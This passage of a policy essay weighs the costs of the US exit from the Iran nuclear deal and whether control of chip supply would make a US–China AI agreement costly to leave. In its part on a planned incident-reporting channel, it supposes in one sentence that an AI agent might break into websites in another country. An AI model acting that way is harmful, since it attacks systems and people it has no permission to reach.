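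By late October the Pentagon had counted 21 American service members dead and 865 wounded. By Boot's count, more than 3,375 people had died in Iran by June, along with at least 2,000 in Lebanon and 26 in Israel. He also cited estimates of $58 billion in damage to the Gulf states and $300 billion to rebuild Iran. The American cost is a little under 1% of a year's US output, while $300 billion is about two thirds of what Iran produced in a year before the 2018 sanctions. So even this war, in which Iran used its own chokepoint, has cost Iran far more relative to its size.

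The Republican Party lost control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. Vice President Vance blamed the war, and 34% of voters called it crucial to their choice, according to ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026). Truthdig's *The Straight of Hormuz Midterms* reports that 74% called it either crucial or a major factor. But about nine in ten voters said the same of the cost of living, according to Hindustan Times' *Five takeaways from democrats' stunning midterm blowout* (2026), which also mentioned tariffs, immigration enforcement and alleged corruption. Bolt's *Here's What a Review of 50 Midterm Polls Reveals About Why Republicans* (2026), on the conservative site Townhall, concluded that the economy, not the war, decided the election. The war and the economy are hard to separate, because a voter angry about the price of diesel may be angry about both.

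The election result was a loss for Trump's party, not for the United States as a state, and the Democrats presumably see it as a gain. It belongs in an account of the consequences leaders face for their decisions.

### Whether the exit led to the war

Critics of the exit argue that it removed limits that were working. In *8 Years Since the JCPOA* (2026), Ploughshares, a foundation that funds work against nuclear weapons, says that people in its field had warned since 2018 of the consequences now unfolding. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted by IBTimes UK, wrote in March that Trump's negotiators were trying to solve problems that the abandoned deal had already dealt with. Kushner argued more cautiously in a Times of Israel blog that none of the steps that followed the exit, including the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, made war inevitable,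 but that each made it "more conceivable".

Defenders of the exit reply that the deal's limits were going to expire. Republicans had objected to the expiry dates from the beginning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and a commentary in The Algemeiner argues that the deal was designed only to buy time.

The expiry dates only partly support this argument. The cap of 5,060 centrifuges took effect in January 2016 and would have expired in January 2026, six weeks before the war. But the limits of 3.67% on enrichment and 300 kg on the stockpile would have lasted until January 2031. Under the deal, Iran could have been installing more centrifuges in 2026, but it could not have held any uranium enriched to 60%. President Obama said in 2015 that breakout time would shrink almost to zero in the deal's 13th to 15th years, around 2028 to 2030. The expiry dates would therefore explain a crisis at the end of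 this decade better than they explain the one in 2025. Israel might have attacked early in anticipation of these dates, but it would have had a weaker case while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

Supporters of the deal never claimed that it ruled out war. Richard Nephew, a former sanctions official, told a Senate committee that the deal's limits would hold for at least ten years and that force would remain available (Nephew 2015). With the deal in place, a president could still have ordered an attack in 2026, but he would have known much more from inspectors about what Iran was doing.

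Another objection is that later governments made their own choices. Biden kept most of the sanctions, Iran enriched to 60%, Israel struck first in 2025, and Trump joined in and then went to war. These choices don't rule out the exit as a cause, because it left each of those governments with worse options than they would otherwise have had. Biden had to negotiate with a government that had good reason to distrust him, and Trump faced an Iran with a large stock of highly enriched uranium.

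More important, the same president left the deal and started the war, and his hostility to Iran's government may explain both decisions. If so, Iran's later conduct and the loss of the deal's limits mattered less than they seem to, and Trump might have attacked even if he had stayed in the deal. Sceptics of the reputation argument make the same objection, that exits are often a symptom of something else.

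Some opponents of the deal dispute that leaving it raised the risk of war. *No Deal Remains Better Than a Bad Deal* (2021), from JINSA, a Washington think tank that focuses on Israel's security, argued that returning to the deal would make a Middle East war more likely.

### Putting a number on the exit's share

The cost of the war that is due to the exit can be defined as the rise in the chance of war multiplied by the cost of the war. If p₁ is the chance of war after the exit, p₀ the chance if the United States had stayed and C the cost of the war, then:

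cost due to the exit = (p₁ − p₀) × C

I have invented the probabilities below, one pair for a critic of the exit and one for a defender who concedes a little.

| | Chance of war after the exit | Chance if the US had stayed | Rise | Cost due to the exit, if C is $280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 50% | 10% | 40 points | $112 billion |
| Defender | 25% | 20% | 5 points | $14 billion |

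The critic's estimate is eight times the defender's, and both pairs of probabilities seem defensible. Someone who agreed with JINSA would put p₀ above p₁, which would mean the exit saved the United States money.

The cost of the war is also uncertain. If half of what households lost to higher fuel prices and interest rates went to other Americans, C falls to about $165 billion and the defender's answer to about $8 billion. If Bilmes's $1 trillion is right, the critic's answer rises to $400 billion. Anything the United States gained from the war should also be subtracted from C. Trump's position is that higher fuel prices are a small price for an Iran without nuclear weapons, and if the war did prevent an Iranian bomb, its net cost would be much lower. Kelanic thinks the war has given Iran more reason to want a bomb.

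Even $8 billion is more than the United States had measurably lost from the exit before 2026. The critic's $112 billion is close to the $150 billion of oil revenue that Iran lost from 2019 to 2024. It is still a much smaller share of the economy, at about 0.4% of one year's American output, compared with Iran's loss of nearly 6% a year for six years.

All these figures show the expected cost of the exit before anyone knew whether a war would come. Assigning the cost afterwards depends instead on the probability that this war would not have happened without the exit. If the exit could only add to the risk, that probability is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, which is 80% on the critic's estimates and 20% on the defender's. The exit's share of the $280 billion would then be $224 billion for the critic and $56 billion for the defender, a narrower gap but still a factor of four.

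### Whether a cost eight years away could have deterred the exit

The delay alone doesn't explain why the potential cost of a war failed to deter Trump in 2018, though distant costs normally count for less. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss of $112 billion in 2026 is worth about $76 billion in 2018, and a loss of $14 billion about $9 billion. Boeing's lost profit was perhaps $1 billion. A president who cared about national losses, and who thought that leaving would raise the chance of such a war by even five points, would have counted that added risk as the largest cost of leaving.

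But presidents also think about their own political losses, which would have seemed to end much earlier. If Trump had won in 2020, he would have left office in January 2025. Voters could punish his party in 2026 for what followed from the 2018 decision only because he lost, returned to office four years later and was president when the war began, which nobody could have planned for at the time of the decision.

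The administration's beliefs were probably the larger obstacle. Warnings were available at the time. Walsh (2018), for example, told a House committee a month after the announcement, before any of the sanctions had returned, that breaking the agreement would harm US national security. But Trump had argued that staying in the deal would lead to an Iranian bomb and a regional arms race. Someone who believes that would see the prospect of a costly war with Iran as a reason to leave, and a costlier war as a stronger reason. The actual cost does not seem to have changed his mind about the war, since he said after the election that he would "do it again".

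An immediate penalty might have worked better, and closing the Strait of Hormuz was the only large one Iran could impose. If Iran could have credibly threatened in May 2018 to close the strait the day the sanctions returned, Washington would have had to weigh the risk of a fuel crisis within months. The threat would not have been credible, because carrying it out would have started the war Iran most wanted to avoid. Iran could risk closing the strait only after it had been attacked, so the prospect of closure might make an American president hesitate to bomb Iran, but not to leave an agreement with it.

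## Whether controlling chip supply would make an AI agreement cheap to leave

In 2018 Iran could not credibly threaten the United States with an immediate penalty for leaving the nuclear deal. China could if the United States left an AI agreement, because it dominates the supply of rare earths and has already used them to make Washington retreat. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI systems, but cutting off a country's chips takes effect much more slowly than cutting off its access to dollars. The worst consequence of leaving would probably be that the other parties started racing to develop AI too, and how much a president would mind depends on how dangerous he thinks the race is.

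No agreement limiting AI exists yet, so much of this is inference from the Iran case and from the chip trade.

### What exists so far

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would begin by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calling them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian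 state agency Sputnik.

Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than a system for reporting incidents. One likely reason for a report is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. For the system to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

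Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The United States or China could leave their joint arrangements tomorrow and lose only a hotline and some goodwill. They have kept their main dispute, over chips, out of their joint bodies. The trade board they agreed on in May 2026 covers "non-sensitive goods", which seems to leave out advanced semiconductors and AI, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

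### What the draft agreements say about leaving

Private researchers have gone much further than governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a ban on AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods.

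*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many, so the ban would cover kinds of models that already exist. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Inspectors would find and count the chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-type chips (Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, about $500,000 for 16) outside a monitored site. The United States and China would run the governing council by consensus. The first article in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also obliges members to help, or at least not to impede, reasonable measures against states that stay out.

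A member could withdraw if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, which is nearly the wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have to do two things first:

1. Give 12 months' notice.
2. During those months, under supervision, send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines out of the country or disable them for good.

After that, the other members could still take "protective actions" against it if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks on its data centres to military strikes as a last resort.

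Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months for leaving. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began could start training again by the time the outsider's data centre was finished. Roughly 70% of the 86 international agreements Finke uses for comparison require longer notice.

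Finke's period protects a member that may have a good reason to leave quickly, while MIRI's protects the remaining members, who want time to see the departing state's chips removed.

Finke assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, so the great powers would be "bound by only minor material factors" and would keep the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. This argument is about AI and doesn't refer to the US exit from the Iran deal, but it comes close to the view that powerful states lose little by leaving. Schmidt measured a modest fall in cooperation, which suggests that reputation alone would not keep a government in the agreement if it believed it was about to win a race for superintelligence.

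### Who controls each step of making a chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design an AI chip using specialised software. A factory in Taiwan prints the design onto silicon in dozens of layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the finest layers. The factory's owner or a contractor then joins the finished processor to stacks of very fast memory, without which it would sit idle much of the time for lack of data.

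| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other factory tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

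The United States therefore has direct authority over design and much of the software and tools. It doesn't have that authority over the steps in the middle, and the Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean government could also stop the supply. In payments, it had to worry about only one big institution outside its territory, SWIFT.

### How American export rules reach foreign factories

American export controls ordinarily cover goods that leave American territory, but the foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods that never enter it. If a factory abroad makes a chip with American software or tools, the United States can treat the chip like an American export and require a licence to sell it to certain buyers. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so the rule can cover almost any advanced chip.

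In 2020 TSMC was making chips in Taiwan that the Chinese company Huawei had designed, and shipping them to China. No American company was a party to the sale. In May the US Commerce Department extended its export rule to cover chips made to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended its shipments in September, because it could not run its factories without American equipment. Huawei had brought in about a seventh of TSMC's revenue, so TSMC gave up far more than Total had.

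Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims that the goods themselves fall under American law. Secondary sanctions don't rely on that claim, but their effect on a company in Taiwan or Lyon is much the same.

Fines alone would not explain why companies obey the rule. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives covered by the rule to Huawei, and the Commerce Department said the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A fine of twice the profit deters only a company that thinks it will more likely than not be caught. Losing access to American tools would be far worse for a chipmaker than any such fine.

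The rule still works. The United States tightened its controls again on 16 November 2026, and South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

Washington has preferred to seek consent from its most important allies, though. When it extended the rule to more chip-making tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted controls of their own. ASML earned more than a third of its revenue in China that year. If the United States left an AI agreement that the Dutch government wanted to keep, and then asked the Dutch to continue restricting sales to China, they would have a good commercial reason to refuse. They would also have leverage that Europe lacked in 2018, because American chip factories need ASML's machines and the engineers who maintain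 them.

The United States could still try to compel them, as it compelled SWIFT. But coercion is more expensive in a network where several members supply something essential. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster, 2021) describes research on the F-35 fighter, which the United States built with its allies. When the United States expelled Turkey from the programme, it had to find new makers for the Turkish parts, at a likely cost of at least $1.5 billion. Chips look more like the F-35 than like dollar clearing, because several countries supply essential parts of the process.

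### Chips that have arrived keep working

| | Dollar payments | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a cut-off | The next payment fails | New deliveries stop, but installed chips run for years |
| Who must cooperate | Mostly banks that need New York | Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies, and probably their governments |
| Substitutes | Yuan payments, barter | Chinese chips, which are slower and scarcer |
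| Ways round | Small refineries with no American business | Smuggling, and renting chips in other countries |
| What the target can withhold | Oil through the Strait of Hormuz, at the risk of war | Rare earths and other minerals |

Suppose a country owns a million advanced chips and would have doubled its stock every year. If its suppliers cut it off, then after one year it has half the chips it would have had, and after two years a quarter. That is a serious loss, but the country keeps its million chips, and the day after the cut-off it can still train anything it could have trained the day before. An Iranian exporter who lost his bank in 2018 was hurt immediately.

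Chip supply matters most if the agreement was a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that stop advancing their AI systems while their stocks of chips keep growing. The leader becomes less safe even though the gap between their best systems doesn't change, because the follower's additional chips would let it close that gap faster. To use invented numbers, if catching up would take 12 months at the start and the follower's computing power doubles each year, catching up might take six months after one year and three after two. Early cheating by a follower isn't necessarily decisive, though. In the paper's own example, a follower that breaks a 36-month pause at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the model's most advanced stage first, in month 39.6.

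The same mechanism gives a leader that is considering leaving a reason to leave early. The longer it waits, the more chips its rivals will have when they restart. A chip embargo would slow how fast they gain chips, but only if the agreement allowed one or the leader had already left.

Rented computing is an exception, because a data centre can lock out a customer within minutes. Chinese companies rent many American chips this way. The November rule requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule probably slows China down now, but it also removes a form of dependence that the United States could have used immediately in a later dispute.

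China seems to be reducing its dependence anyway. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the best Nvidia chip China may buy is the second-tier H200, and that China has ordered few of them while it builds up its own industry. He also thought China was "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying that the controls work. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, long before the main American controls, which fits Stuster's suspicion that rivals build alternatives whether or not a dominant state abuses its position.

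### Rare earths in 2025

China's control over minerals is at least as concentrated as American control over chips. The country produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used to make the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and hard drives.

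The two countries used these chokepoints against each other several times within a year:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens its chip controls | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Imposes high tariffs | Requires licences to export seven rare earths |
| May 2025 | Restricts chip-design software and some jet-engine parts | Approves few licences for magnets |
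| June–July 2025 | Lifts the software restrictions and lets Nvidia sell its H20 chip again | Approves more licences |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | Announces much wider rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the blacklist extension for a year | Suspends the wider controls and the mineral ban for a year |

China's licences worked quickly. Carmakers keep only a few weeks' worth of magnets, and in May 2025 Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran short. In its October controls, China also copied the American method, claiming authority over goods made abroad that contained even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month, and each side suspended its newest measures.

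According to The Straits Times, the mineral controls helped force Washington to back down. But Washington mostly gave up recent measures, such as the software restrictions and the extended blacklist. It kept the older bans on the best chips, and the Netherlands still doesn't let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. China's threats seem to prevent new US restrictions more reliably than they reverse existing ones.

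Even that has limits, since Washington issued the November 2026 rule days before the Shenzhen summit, when China's pause on its mineral ban was about to run out. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, complaining that the rule broke the two leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended the pause until 27 January 2027. The new date was close to the end of the trade truce on 10 January, and the extension left China's general licensing system in place, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). An economist in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thought bringing back the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce.

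China's threat is more credible than Iran's was, because rare earths earn China only a few billion dollars a year and it would lose little by delaying export licences. If the United States left an AI agreement and tried to cut off China's chips, American factories might run out of magnets before Chinese laboratories ran short of computing power.

This advantage will probably shrink. In July 2025 the US government bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed a minimum price for its products. New mines and refineries take years to build, though new chip factories do too.

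Such a fight could hurt allies too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports from its Chinese plant. European carmakers, which had no part in the dispute, warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

### What a leaver loses when its rivals race too

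Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the United States left. The United States could not expect the same from China in an AI agreement, because nobody would compensate China for holding back and every month of waiting would put it further behind. Scher and colleagues say their draft needs barriers to withdrawal because of this risk that one country leaves to race and others follow.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the choice into a formula. A leading state and a follower each decide whether to pause or race. If the follower pauses, the leader should pause too as long as

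C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) × P_lose − 1

C is how bad a catastrophe would be, and W is how much worse it is to lose the race safely than to win it safely. s is the chance that a system built in a race is safe. P_lose is the leader's chance of losing if both sides do the same thing, and B is how much racing alone improves its odds. The right-hand side shrinks as P_lose shrinks. A leader that is far ahead therefore has less reason to break a pause, because it would probably win anyway.

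To see the size of the effect, suppose that winning safely is worth 100, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −100. Suppose also that a system built in a race has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that racing alone triples a state's odds of winning. These values and the two leads are invented.

| | Large chip lead | Small chip lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both pause or both race | 90% | 60% |
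| Chance of winning if only the leaver races | 96% | 82% |
| Value of staying in the agreement | 90 | 60 |
| Value of leaving if the rival keeps pausing | 77 | 65 |
| Value of leaving if the rival races too | 71 | 44 |

A state with a large lead loses by leaving whether or not its rival leaves too, because it gains six points in its chance of winning but takes on a 10% risk of disaster. A state with a small lead gains a little if its rival keeps pausing and loses a lot if it doesn't, so it should leave only if it thinks the chance of the rival leaving too is below about one in four. This is the opposite of the Iran case, in which the state with the most leverage had the least to lose.

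The result depends on two assumptions that a real government might reject. One is that racing is dangerous. If a president thinks the chance of catastrophe is zero, the state with the large lead gets 90 by staying. It gets 96 by leaving if its rival pauses and 90 if its rival races, so leaving can't hurt it. Trump took a similar view of the Iran deal in 2018.

The other assumption is that the pause preserves the lead. Scher and colleagues admit their agreement would give up the American technological lead. A state that expected staying to cut its chance of winning from 90% to below 71% would do better to leave, even with its rival racing and a 10% risk of disaster. The column for a small lead may also be the more realistic one. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues guess that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch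 up in about six months.

### Terms that would make leaving expensive

A long notice period helps without relying on anyone's goodwill. If every member must give 12 months' notice, and China gives notice the day after the United States does, the American head start is one day. But a departing state can spend the year building power stations, ordering chips and planning training runs without breaking any limit. Finke raises a similar problem with agreements that end on a fixed date, because developers would use the final months to get ready.

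Giving up the chips would cost far more. At $500,000 for 16 chips, a country with ten million of them would surrender hardware that cost over $300 billion. But the United States would lose its chips only if it handed them over voluntarily or gave in to force, and another government seems unlikely to bomb data centres in Virginia. As with snapback, the penalty would in practice threaten only the weaker members. Scher and colleagues concede that even a weak state may not be deterred, citing North Korea.

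They mention three stronger devices that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Members could place their main data centres in other countries, which would seize or destroy them if the owner left. Or members could build every new chip with a lock that needs regular approval from several governments. If approvals lasted a month, a state that left would lose the use of its chips within a month. Access to chips would then work like access to dollar payments, except that the United States would depend on other states as much as they depended on it.

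The Iran case suggests caution about relying on third countries. A host would have to seize American property while its own banks depended on American clearing. Western countries did freeze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, most of it in Belgium, but they acted together with the United States and still argued for years about whether they could spend the money. An automatic lock would be safer than relying on a host's decision, if engineers could build one that neither hackers nor the owner could defeat.

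States could also agree to forfeit a deposit if they left early, which the Iran deal did not require. Suppose each state deposited $100 billion with a custodian and got it back with interest if it stayed until the agreement ended. A state that thought it had a one-in-ten chance of leaving early would expect to lose $10 billion. It should accept if the deposit persuaded its rivals to take on limits it valued at more than $10 billion.

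### Whether a dominant state would sign

A government that intends to stay loses little by agreeing to terms that would hurt it if it left, and it may get a better agreement in return. It might insist on such terms if it expected its lead to shrink, because the terms would still bind its rivals after they caught up. An American president who expected Chinese chips to be competitive in five years would find this argument more persuasive than one who expected that to take more than 20.

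There are also strong objections. A treaty that let Beijing switch off American data centres would create a military vulnerability, and Congress would probably see it that way. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification and precedent, and warns that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to break the agreement outright. An open exit with a year's notice might be safer for everyone than secret cheating.

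Past practice suggests that great powers make agreements easy for themselves to leave. Scher and colleagues could not readily find a precedent for their requirement that a state give up its equipment when it leaves. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each on six months' notice, and neither treaty set a penalty for leaving.

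Finke expects governments to accept more intrusive terms if they come to fear AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Back then, they accepted international inspections that had been unthinkable before. But the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came out of that fear, still lets any member leave on three months' notice.
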